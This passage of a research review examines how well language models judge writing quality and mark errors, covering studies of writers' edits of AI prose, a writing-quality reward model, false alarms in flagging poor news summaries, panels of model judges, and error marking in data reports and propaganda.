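| Lack of specific detail | 7 | – | "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm" |
| Inconsistent tense | 4 | – | Snowflakes "began to drift", which the writer changed to "drifted" |

The last three categories account for the remaining 17% of edits. In the main study the writers chose "Other" only 10 times, so the list seems to cover the faults they wanted to label. But they may not have all used the categories in the same way. The tense example, for instance, is in the past tense both before and after the edit, and another writer could easily have labeled it awkward wording.

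Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The spans they marked matched with an average precision of 0.57, or 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it needless exposition. Both labels are fair, so the lower figure overstates how much the writers disagreed.

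### What an edit shows that a rating doesn't

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, though the paragraphs came from the same three models. A low score may reflect a harsh scorer, and it doesn't identify the problem. Asking people to choose between two different paragraphs avoids the effect of harsh scoring, but it still doesn't identify the problem, because the paragraphs can differ in many ways and both may be bad.

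An edit leaves most of the paragraph unchanged, so the writer's preference can be traced to particular words. It also shows what kind of change the writer wanted. In LAMP, 74% of edits replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. The additions show what was missing, which an editor can't show by marking spans of the existing text.

But an edit shows only that the writer preferred an alternative, and the original may have been just as good. These writers were paid to edit and told to improve the text as they saw fit, and a professional can nearly always think of another way to phrase something. Even paragraphs that scored 10 received 2.4 edits on average, compared with 10.2 for those that scored 2.

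Edits for cliché and awkward wording were rarer in paragraphs with higher scores, which suggests that these faults made a paragraph worse. Edits for needless exposition and lack of detail stayed about as common, perhaps because even the best model paragraphs had these faults, or because such edits depend more on how each writer likes to work. Some edits added facts that no reader could have noticed were missing. For example, one writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the fact that a woman hadn't told people her boyfriend was black. By the researchers' rough measure, about 30% of the edits other than deletions changed the meaning.

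The study does not include edits of the original published paragraphs for comparison. Several writers said human prose needs fewer changes, but the pilot writers, at least, knew they were editing AI text. If the writers had edited the *New Yorker* paragraphs without knowing the source, the number of edits would have shown how much professionals change when the writing is already good.

### Models as editors

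Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked the same three models to find the faults, after showing them 2, 5 or 25 examples of the writers' edits. The results with five examples were:

| Annotator, compared with a writer | Precision, any category | Precision, same category |
|---|---|---|
| Another writer | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.21 |

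Going from 5 examples to 25 didn't help, and Llama's precision fell to 0.38.

These figures are much higher than GPT-5's precision of about 0.14 on slop, but the writers here marked far more of the text. If the average edited span were ten words long, eight edits would cover 80 of a paragraph's 205 words, and random marking would have a precision of about 0.39.

The researchers left out recall, so a model that marked only the most florid metaphor in each paragraph could score well and still miss most of what the writers changed.

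To have the models rewrite faulty passages, the researchers gave them a separate prompt for each category of fault, with 25 examples of writers' rewrites. Twelve of the 18 writers then ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing which was which: the model's original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. Three writers ranked each of 200 paragraphs, none of which they had seen before. The model rewrote spans it had selected itself in half of the paragraphs and spans a writer had selected in the other half.

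| Who chose the spans for the model to rewrite | Average rank of original | Average rank of model's edit | Average rank of writer's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.47 |
| A writer | 2.47 | 1.99 | 1.53 |

Other writers ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. So they usually saw the edits as improvements, though they had similar training to the editors and had learned the same list of faults.

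The model's edits ranked no better when a writer had chosen the spans. The researchers conclude that models are limited by their ability to rewrite rather than their ability to find faults. But these paragraphs needed an edit about every 25 words, and trimming almost anywhere may improve such prose. An editor with a good draft and one bad paragraph has a different problem, because most of the work is finding that paragraph.

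The models were best at simplifying purple prose. One model shortened the line about confusion and haze in the park to "he remained confused". They were worst at supplying detail. When a model had to make a vague description of a man more specific, it added "his face a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect", the kind of phrase the writers had been deleting.

### A benchmark and a model trained on edits

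In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same researchers (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) next asked which of two texts is better written. Each edited paragraph could be compared with its original, so they combined the writers' rankings from the editing study with four other collections to make the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 comparisons.

They also trained a Writing Quality Reward Model. Reward models score texts, often so that another model can learn from the scores. The best version started from ModernBERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It was trained on 1,000 pairs from a slightly larger edition of LAMP. Each pair supplied four training examples. Two contained both versions, once in each order, and the model had to pick the edited one. The other two contained one version each, and the model had to predict the writer's score, adjusted for how harshly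 that writer scored. The researchers also trained versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, some with explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the best of these scored 70.2% on the benchmark, against 74.3% for the ModernBERT version.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's o3 and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

| Texts compared (source of the right answer) | Reward model | o3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
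|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published author and AI imitation (author assumed better) | 99.8 | 67.7 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 7.5 |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories (experts' rankings) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
| Edited and unedited LAMP paragraphs (writers' rankings) | 72.6 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 37.8 |
| Award-winning author and student imitation (author assumed better) | 67.3 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
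| Answers from two chatbots (public votes) | 51.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 | 40.9 |

On the LAMP paragraphs, all four general models did worse than guessing. Every pair appeared in both orders, so always choosing the first text would have produced a score of 50. The models seem to have had a steady bias against the paragraphs the writers preferred. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o's average from 40.9 to 54.3, but its score on the LAMP paragraphs rose only from 37.8 to 40.3. Apparently a model can mark a cliché when told to look for one and still choose the paragraph that contains it.

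The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 depends heavily on the first row. The answer key for that row always counts the published author's text as better, so Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, scores 100 simply by recognising the AI's text. Without that row, the averages are 67.9 for the reward model and 63.5 for o3. On the other four rows, the reward model is clearly ahead only on the LAMP paragraphs, the kind of text it was trained on. It ties with o3 on the student imitations and loses on the other two. It had evidently learned what writers like these prefer, but that doesn't make it a better judge of prose in general.

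A further test with nine professional writers supports the narrower claim. They ranked a model's first draft (average rank 2.26), a randomly chosen revision (2.09), and the revision that the reward model scored highest out of up to 20 (1.58). When the reward model's scores for two versions differed by half a point or less, writers agreed with its choice only 55% of the time, but this rose to 80% when the scores differed by more than three points. An editor could therefore use the reward model to choose between revisions when their scores are far apart. However, it doesn't mark the faulty passages, and its scores were only weakly related to the slop labels.

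### Later tests of literary judgment

Some of the general models' errors might be due to differences in length or small mistakes in the texts. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to control for both in 1,800 pairs of model-written creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with clear errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text.

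Fourteen model judges were right 53.9% of the time on average, which Ying and colleagues describe as no better than chance. The best judges did better than chance on the 1,200 English pairs, where ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. On the same pairs, o3 scored 48.1%. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

The highest score, 81.8% in English, came from a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Ying and colleagues attribute its score to the reasoning, but two other models in the same series also reason first and scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. Some other difference between the models probably matters more.

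Newer models still often prefer AI prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from published computer-science papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then chose the replacement over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge used a scoring guide that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, it chose the replacement every time. Li and colleagues found that such guides tended to be checklists of the paper's claims and results, which reward a section for summarizing the whole paper.

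They then had a model revise the instructions for writing the guides until the human sections scored higher than the model sections. On held-out papers, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. A model judge can therefore favour human prose if it has suitable criteria. But the researchers assumed that the human sections were better, and no readers compared them with the model sections. The best evidence that the new guides measure quality is that human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in well-written papers but by only 0.37 in poorly written ones.

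*LitReview Arena* (2026) includes the human judgments missing from this test, though only for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's for overall usefulness, with Elo ratings (scores from head-to-head contests, as in chess) of 310 and 2,490. The judge agreed more closely with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, where their scores correlated at 0.55.

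Results that favour model judges tend to come from similarly concrete questions. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B judged how well texts met the requirements of their briefs and scored 93.6 on a correlation measure, compared with 95.7 for human annotators. By contrast, none of the models tested in *CLIN* (2026) closely matched human ratings of attractiveness or emotion in short Persian literary texts.

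Another approach is to add faults deliberately, which avoids the doubt about whether an edited passage was bad to begin with. *What is Good?* (2026) took five passages from canonical literature and damaged one feature at a time. A DeepSeek model's scores depended heavily on structure and voice but fell only slightly when the vocabulary was simplified. The model therefore detected some kinds of damage, but the sample was very small and the model may have recognised the famous originals.

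Whether human prose is better than AI prose also depends on the reader. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people rated human and AI stories about equally on 9 of 11 qualities and preferred the AI stories on the other two. The model judge was still wrong, because it strongly favoured the AI stories overall.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. MFA-trained writers wrote some of the passages, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the others. The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, but the general readers preferred the AI writing. A model judge that favours AI prose may therefore be closer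 to general readers than to editors. However, the general readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa was 0.08, against 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers), so their preferences are a poor standard of quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained OpenAI's model further on each author's complete works. Now even the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI's writing, by an estimated 58% to 42%, as did the general readers, by 70% to 30%. A benchmark that always counts the human text as better would mark most of those choices wrong.

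## Finding the few bad summaries among many good ones

The AI paragraphs in the editing studies had faults almost everywhere, but developers often have a system that usually produces acceptable text and want to find the few bad outputs.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested this on news summaries. They used SummEval, a public collection of 100 articles, each summarized by the same 16 systems. Three people who had built summarization systems rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (whether it is well organized), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether it keeps to the important information). Crowdworkers also rated every summary.

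Li and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, the same definitions and asked them to rate one quality at a time, writing a short analysis before each rating. All nine models date from about 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Gemini Pro returned unusable fractions, so the results cover only the other eight. The developers' ratings were the reference, and a rating of 3 or less counted as unacceptable.

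### What overall accuracy hides

The table gives precision and recall for the unacceptable summaries. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, give GPT-4's accuracy on all the summaries and the accuracy of a judge that passes every summary.

| Quality | Share unacceptable | GPT-4 precision / recall | Crowdworkers' precision / recall | GPT-4 accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything |
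|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 73% | 59% |
| Consistency | 9.6% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 94% | 90% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.09 / 0.30 | 93% | 93% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 75% | 79% |

Of 1,000 summaries, 71 have unacceptable fluency. GPT-4 catches about 31 of them and wrongly flags 28 good ones. Compared with a judge that passes every summary, it gets those 31 right but those 28 wrong, so it is correct on only three more summaries. On relevance, GPT-4 is less accurate than that judge, even though it finds more than two-thirds of the bad summaries and the judge finds none.

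When GPT-4 called a summary incoherent, it was usually right, but it missed half of the incoherent summaries, so a developer would have to read all the unflagged summaries to find the others. When it checked for relevance, it missed fewer bad summaries, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

The crowdworkers did much worse. Their precision was close to the share of bad summaries in the collection, so their flags were hardly better than random ones.

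### False alarms when faults are rare

GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 3% of the summaries with acceptable fluency. That is a low rate, but there were 13 times as many good summaries as bad ones. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If a model flags 43% of bad summaries and 3% of good ones, its precision on SummEval, where 7.1% of summaries are bad, is 0.52. At the same rates, precision would be 0.78 if one summary in five were bad, and 0.13 if one in a hundred were, with about seven good summaries flagged for each bad one. This matters more as writing systems improve and bad summaries become rarer. *References Matter* (2025) notes that SummEval's summaries come from systems that were leading between 2017 and 2019. In that paper's own study, raters usually scored summaries by more recent language models above human-written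 ones.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) gives a more extreme example from medicine. Clinicians considered 6.7% of 120 answers unsafe, but the main model judge flagged 44%. It caught every answer the clinicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were right. The perfect recall is based on only about eight unsafe answers. A random sample must be very large to contain enough rare faults to measure recall well. The researchers therefore also tested the judge on a set built to contain more unsafe answers, and it again missed none.

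A judge with many false alarms can still help to estimate how common a fault is. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation

share flagged = f + (r − f) × p

A developer can measure r and f on a small labeled sample, count the judge's flags in a large collection, and solve for p. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, applied a similar correction to 14 models that checked AI-written feedback on students' programs. The models typically caught less than a quarter of the invalid comments, but after the correction, the estimated share of valid comments was off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that r and f stay the same on new texts, and it doesn't show which comments are invalid.

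### Marking down one quality for another

Li and colleagues read the models' explanations in 1,156 cases, mostly ones where a single model disagreed with the developers but a panel of three models did not. The models often lowered a score on one criterion for a fault that belonged under another. GPT-4 marked summaries down for coherence because of missing capital letters or false statements. Claude Sonnet rated some summaries as inconsistent with the article because they lacked a central theme.

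Length also skewed the models' ratings. GPT-4 tended to underrate summaries of one or two sentences, and Llama 3 70B tended to rate long ones as irrelevant. Llama gave a coherence score of 2 to a one-sentence summary about Chelsea's offer for a Japanese footballer, while the developers gave it 5, 5 and 4. Li and colleagues found each of these faults in roughly 4% to 11% of the cases.

The models could also be too generous. One summary copies the opening of an article about Barcelona's manager and then repeats that the club is "very happy" with him. The developers gave it 4, 2 and 2 for coherence. GPT-4 gave it 5 and explained that the repetition reinforced the main point.

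The prompts may have encouraged the mixing. Each prompt covered a single quality, so a model that detected a false statement while rating fluency could record it only in the fluency rating. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a similar problem with a model judge for a chatbot that takes food orders. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about faults in the customer's cart or the order confirmation under brand voice.

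Li and colleagues suggest asking for one overall rating instead. That would avoid the problem with headings, but the developer would no longer learn what was wrong. Letting the judge report every fault it finds under its own heading might be better, though they did not test this.

Newer models seem to separate the qualities more clearly than crowdworkers do. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely a rater's scores for different qualities matched. The average alpha over all pairs of qualities was 0.45 for the crowdworkers, who seem to have rated one general impression four times, compared with 0.05 for the developers, 0.10 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. But the models grouped the qualities differently from the developers. For example, the alpha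 between coherence and fluency scores was 0.53 for Gemma and −0.17 for the developers.

### Newer models and mistakes in the reference ratings

Some of the disagreements between the models and the developers in Li and colleagues' test came from the developers' mistakes. One summary states that the cyclist Bradley Wiggins won his medals at the 2016 Olympics, which had not yet happened. All three developers gave it 5 for consistency. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet gave it 3, 2 and 2, and each identified the error. Li and colleagues wrongly list this as a failure of the models.

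A more general problem with the fluency ratings is that the developers apparently didn't penalize capitalization errors, although SummEval's definition of fluency rules them out. Most names in the summaries are in lower case, yet the developers' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which received the same definition, gave the same rating as the developers only 13% and 25% of the time, with alphas of −0.38 and −0.19. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the missing capitals may be part of the reason, in which case the models agreed less with the developers partly because they followed the definition.

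The models' internal activity also contained some information about fluency that their scores left out. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the developers' fluency ratings from each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. The best classifiers reached an alpha of about 0.6. Training a classifier on the models' own scores also helped, but less.

On the other three qualities, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with the developers fairly well. For relevance, their alphas were 0.47 and 0.51, while the average alpha between one developer and the other two was 0.42. For consistency, the models reached 0.65 and 0.55, compared with 0.75 for a developer. But these figures measure agreement across the whole scale, not how many of the bad summaries the models found.

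*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. It counted a summary as inconsistent if any developer had given it less than 5, which raised the share of bad summaries from 9.6% to 18.4%. GPT-5 Mini matched this label 88.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.9%, compared with 81.6% for labelling every summary consistent. The paper does not report recall for the bad summaries.

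Two of the researchers then reread 100 of the 242 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. Both models disagreed with the label on 63 of these, and the researchers' final verdict favoured the models on 55 of them, including all 34 that both models had flagged. The researchers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Still, the Wiggins case shows that labelling errors exist, and some of the false alarms in the older test were probably real faults.

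### Panels of judges

Averaging the ratings of models with different weaknesses might cancel some of their errors. Li and colleagues tried every combination of two to eight models. They also compared a panel of three strong models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet) with one of three weak models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Prometheus 2). The table shows F1 on the unacceptable summaries.

| Quality | Best strong model | Strong panel | Best weak model | Weak panel |
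|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong panel's gains are small. On fluency, the improvement amounts to catching about two more of the collection's 114 bad summaries, which could easily be luck. A panel is more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. On consistency, the median F1 was 0.44 for a single model and 0.58 for a panel of three.

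Panels help little when their members make the same mistakes. All three strong models gave the repetitive Barcelona summary a 4 or 5, so averaging could not correct them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how correlated judges' errors were when they chose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 within panels built from one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Three votes are therefore equivalent to 1.03 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.27 at 0.68.

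More varied panels should therefore do better. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels rating sentiment and toxicity were less biased when their members could differ in settings as well as in model. Adding a second judge helped most, and each further judge helped less.

The best voting rule depends on whether the judges are too lenient or too strict. In Jain and colleagues' study, they were too lenient. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges marked invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments.

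Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, had the opposite problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. They used 21 model judges, each looking for one fault, such as shallow reasoning or AI-style phrasing. With a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each fault, the judges raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test responses, and only 24 were right. The researchers then ran most of the judges three to five times and kept a flag only if every run raised it. They also chose among Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 for each fault, and rewrote many instructions so that only clear or pervasive faults would count. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were right.

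Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%, but the researchers introduced the repeated runs along with other changes, so the effect of the repeated runs alone is unclear. They also adjusted the judges on the same responses they used to measure the result. The judges caught all 570 severe faults in a separate set, but the researchers had designed those faults to be unmistakable. The judge for shallow writing now flags 0.12% of responses, down from 55%, and may well miss writing that is only moderately shallow.

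### Missing information

A summary can also be bad because of what it leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of complete medical consultation notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then measured how often a model judge scored the flawed copy below the original. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Doctors in a separate study caught missing facts about as often as other errors, so the difficulty may be specific to models.

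Rewording the prompt or taking several votes made little difference. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and check the note for each one helped more, because it then had something specific to look for. With the best prompt of this kind, the model found 37% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. If one note in ten were missing a fact, about 40% of the model's flags would be correct.

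## Errors in reports written from data, and propaganda in news

Anyone can check a weather report line by line against the measurements behind it, whereas readers can disagree about whether a summary is coherent. Kasner and colleagues had 45 crowdworkers and six models mark the errors in 1,200 reports written from data. They also tested the models on translations and on propaganda in news articles, where there is no data to consult.

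When the study came out in April 2025, Kasner and colleagues wrote in the abstract that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the March 2026 version, they call the agreement "only moderate" and emphasize instead that the models made errors at about the same rate as the crowdworkers. That result comes from rereading individual marks, and it casts doubt on the agreement scores.

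### Weather, phones and football

The researchers downloaded new data that no model could have seen in training: five-day weather forecasts, phone specifications and records of football matches. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and two much smaller models then wrote reports of about five sentences from the data. Annotators could mark six kinds of fault:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The data shows otherwise | A low of 2°C when the temperature never drops below 4°C |
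| Not checkable | The data can't confirm it | "both teams display aggressive play" |
| Misleading | True, but distorted or missing something important | Implying that a phone has many sensors when it has only the four listed |
| Incoherent | Unnatural phrasing, or out of place | Teams had equal chances "until the first half ended scoreless" |
| Repetitive | The report has already stated the fact | A second mention of the phone's battery |
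| Other | Any other problem | – |

To select crowdworkers, the researchers had 230 native English speakers complete a tutorial and mark five reports. They invited only the 50 whose marks matched the researchers' own with an F1 above 0.5. This was a demanding standard, because the seven researchers who prepared the reference marks had an average F1 of 0.44 with one another when they all annotated the same 12 reports. But the researchers picked the five test reports by hand and may have chosen clearer ones.

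One crowdworker marked each of the 1,200 reports, and those marks became the reference. A second crowdworker marked 475 of the reports, which made it possible to measure how well two crowdworkers agreed.

### The models and their instructions

Three of the models were reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The other three were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. All six date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the scores below don't show what current models can do.

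The prompt defined each category and gave a short example. The model had to return a list of marks, each with the reason first, then the exact words, then the category. The prompt also included the kind of advice an experienced annotator might give a new one. The model had to mark the whole incorrect fact instead of a single word, skip anything it was unsure about, accept rounded temperatures and ignore subjective praise such as "a lightweight smartphone". If it found nothing wrong, it had to return an empty list.

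### The gamma score

F1 gives no credit for marks that are close but don't overlap. Suppose a report describes light winds as "moderate, ranging from 1 to 3 m/s", and a person marks "moderate" while a model marks only the numbers. Both marks may refer to the same problem, but F1 is zero because they share no characters. F1 also doesn't correct for marks that overlap by chance.

Kasner and colleagues therefore also report *gamma*. As *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, explains, gamma is meant for tasks in which annotators decide both where the spans lie and what to call them. The calculation begins by pairing one annotator's marks with the other's in whichever way gives the best overall fit. Each pair then adds to a total called the *disorder*, which grows with the distance between the two marks' boundaries and grows again if their categories differ. Marks left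 without a partner add to it too. The score is

gamma = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disorder and De is the disorder expected by chance. This is the same form as Krippendorff's alpha. A perfect match scores 1, chance scores 0, and there is no lower limit. A gamma of 0.30 means that the two sets of marks have 30% less disorder than chance would produce.

Gamma is undefined when either annotator has marked nothing, so it leaves out the texts that one of them considered clean.

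### Agreement on the data reports

The table compares each model's marks with the reference, using figures from the 2025 edition. The 2026 text gives slightly higher strict F1 scores for DeepSeek-R1 (0.23) and Llama (0.18), but the same gammas.

| Annotator | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Gamma | Marks per report | Reports left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 36% |
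| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | 2.5 | 29% |

In most cases, the top three models agreed with a crowdworker at least as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other, partly because agreement between crowdworkers was low. The researchers agreed with one another much better than any model agreed with a crowdworker, with an average gamma of 0.40 on their 12 shared reports.

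Results also varied by subject. The best gamma scores, all from o3-mini, were 0.33 on football, 0.26 on weather and 0.19 on phones. On the phone reports, the crowdworkers made 809 marks and o3-mini made 272.

Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, because this version of R1 was built from Llama. R1's gamma was 0.19, and Llama's was 0.11. o3-mini also did much better than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers used as an ordinary model, nearly matched o3-mini on F1.

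Llama and GPT-4o marked errors in more than 90% of the reports, even though they had written some of them and might have favoured their own writing. The crowdworkers left 29% of the reports unmarked, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini left even more unmarked. R1's written reasoning shows how it could do this. It checked one phone report sentence by sentence, confirmed the screen, camera and battery against the specifications, and marked only the claim that the phone had a Qualcomm chip, because the data listed Mediatek.

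### Guidelines, examples and step-by-step reasoning

Kasner and colleagues tried several prompts on 84 other reports that they had annotated themselves. Removing the advice and the short examples made the results worse. Adding five complete annotated reports helped one model and hurt another. The researchers suspect that the length and complexity of the annotated reports distracted the models, and they recommend writing detailed guidelines instead, especially for ambiguous cases.

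They also asked ordinary models to reason step by step before answering, which made Llama 3.3 drop marks it had made with the standard prompt. One report described a 4–3 win for the Brazilian football team Ituano, "with Leozinho and Salatiel contributing to their victory". Two other players had also scored for Ituano, and both a human annotator and Llama with the standard prompt marked the phrase as misleading. When told to reason first, Llama identified the missing scorers but returned an empty list, on the grounds that the sentence didn't claim to name them all.

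The sentence that Llama excused is literally true, but it can still be misleading, because the guidelines define a misleading statement as one that is technically true and omits something important. Written reasoning can help a model find an error, as it did for R1 with the Qualcomm chip, but it can also lead the model to excuse one. Reasoning may have helped R1 and not Llama because only R1 was trained to reason.

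### Propaganda in news articles

The propaganda task used 100 articles from the collection described in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built the collection with professional annotators after finding that ordinary annotators tended not to recognise propaganda when they agreed with its message. They chose its 18 categories because a reader can recognise them without looking anything up. The categories include loaded language ("a lone lawmaker's childish shouting"), name-calling ("Bush the Lesser"), appeals to fear, false choices between two options, and straw men.

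Many of these propaganda techniques are faults of argument that an editor might want to remove, although propaganda can be well written. Finding them requires more interpretation than checking a report's temperature against the data.

All six models agreed poorly with the experts:

| Annotator | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Gamma | Marks per article | Average length of a mark (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
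| Gemini 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 18.5 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 8.0 | 59 |
| o3-mini | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 5.7 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 2.4 | 91 |
| Experts (final marks) | – | – | – | 14.2 | 40 |

Lenient F1 is at least 2.5 times as high as strict F1 for every model, so the models often marked a passage that the experts had marked but named a different technique. This mistake is easy to make because the 18 categories overlap. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that a passage casting doubt on someone often also contains name-calling or loaded language.

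Most of the models also made far too few marks. GPT-4o made 2.4 per article, while the experts made 14.2. Gemini made more marks than the experts and had the best recall, at 0.48 on the lenient count, but its lenient precision was only 0.28.

The models may have performed poorly partly because the prompt only defined the techniques, without the examples and advice that had helped on the data reports. The experts received definitions, examples and an annotation scheme, and they settled their final marks by discussion. But the models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the collection had been public since 2019 and could have been in their training data.

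Kasner and colleagues conclude that the models were well below expert level, comparing a best gamma of 0.16, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 0.31 for the experts before discussion. But their table gives Gemini a gamma of 0.20, and the 0.31 comes from a trial in which four annotators marked six articles. On the full collection, the two pairs of experts had gammas of 0.24 and 0.28. These figures make the gap between the best model and the experts much smaller.

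Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because the experts' gammas measure agreement between two people working separately, while the models' gammas measure agreement between a model and the marks that experts agreed on after discussion. When Da San Martino and colleagues compared each expert's first marks with the agreed ones, gamma was between 0.39 and 0.74. But those experts helped decide the agreed marks, so their scores are too high to be a fair standard for a model.

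The experts disagreed mainly because they overlooked things. In the first round, 11,122 marks were made by just one of the two experts in a team, and after discussion both agreed to keep 53% of them. If a model had been compared with a single expert, many valid marks that the expert had missed would have counted as false alarms.

### Rereading the marks

Seven of the researchers reviewed 216 of the models' marks to find out whether the low agreement came from mistakes by the models or by the people. Half the marks came from the data reports and half from the propaganda articles, and the reviewers didn't know which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% of the marks correct and another 9% partly correct. The results for the models' stated reasons were similar.

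Because the correct marks had so little overlap with the human annotators' marks (24% on the strict count, 51% on the lenient one), the researchers also reread 108 of the crowdworkers' marks on the data reports. Each column of the table covers 108 marks:

| Verdict | Models, data reports | Crowdworkers, data reports | Models, propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 | 55 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 | 6 |
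| Real problem, wrong category | 13 | 17 | 14 |
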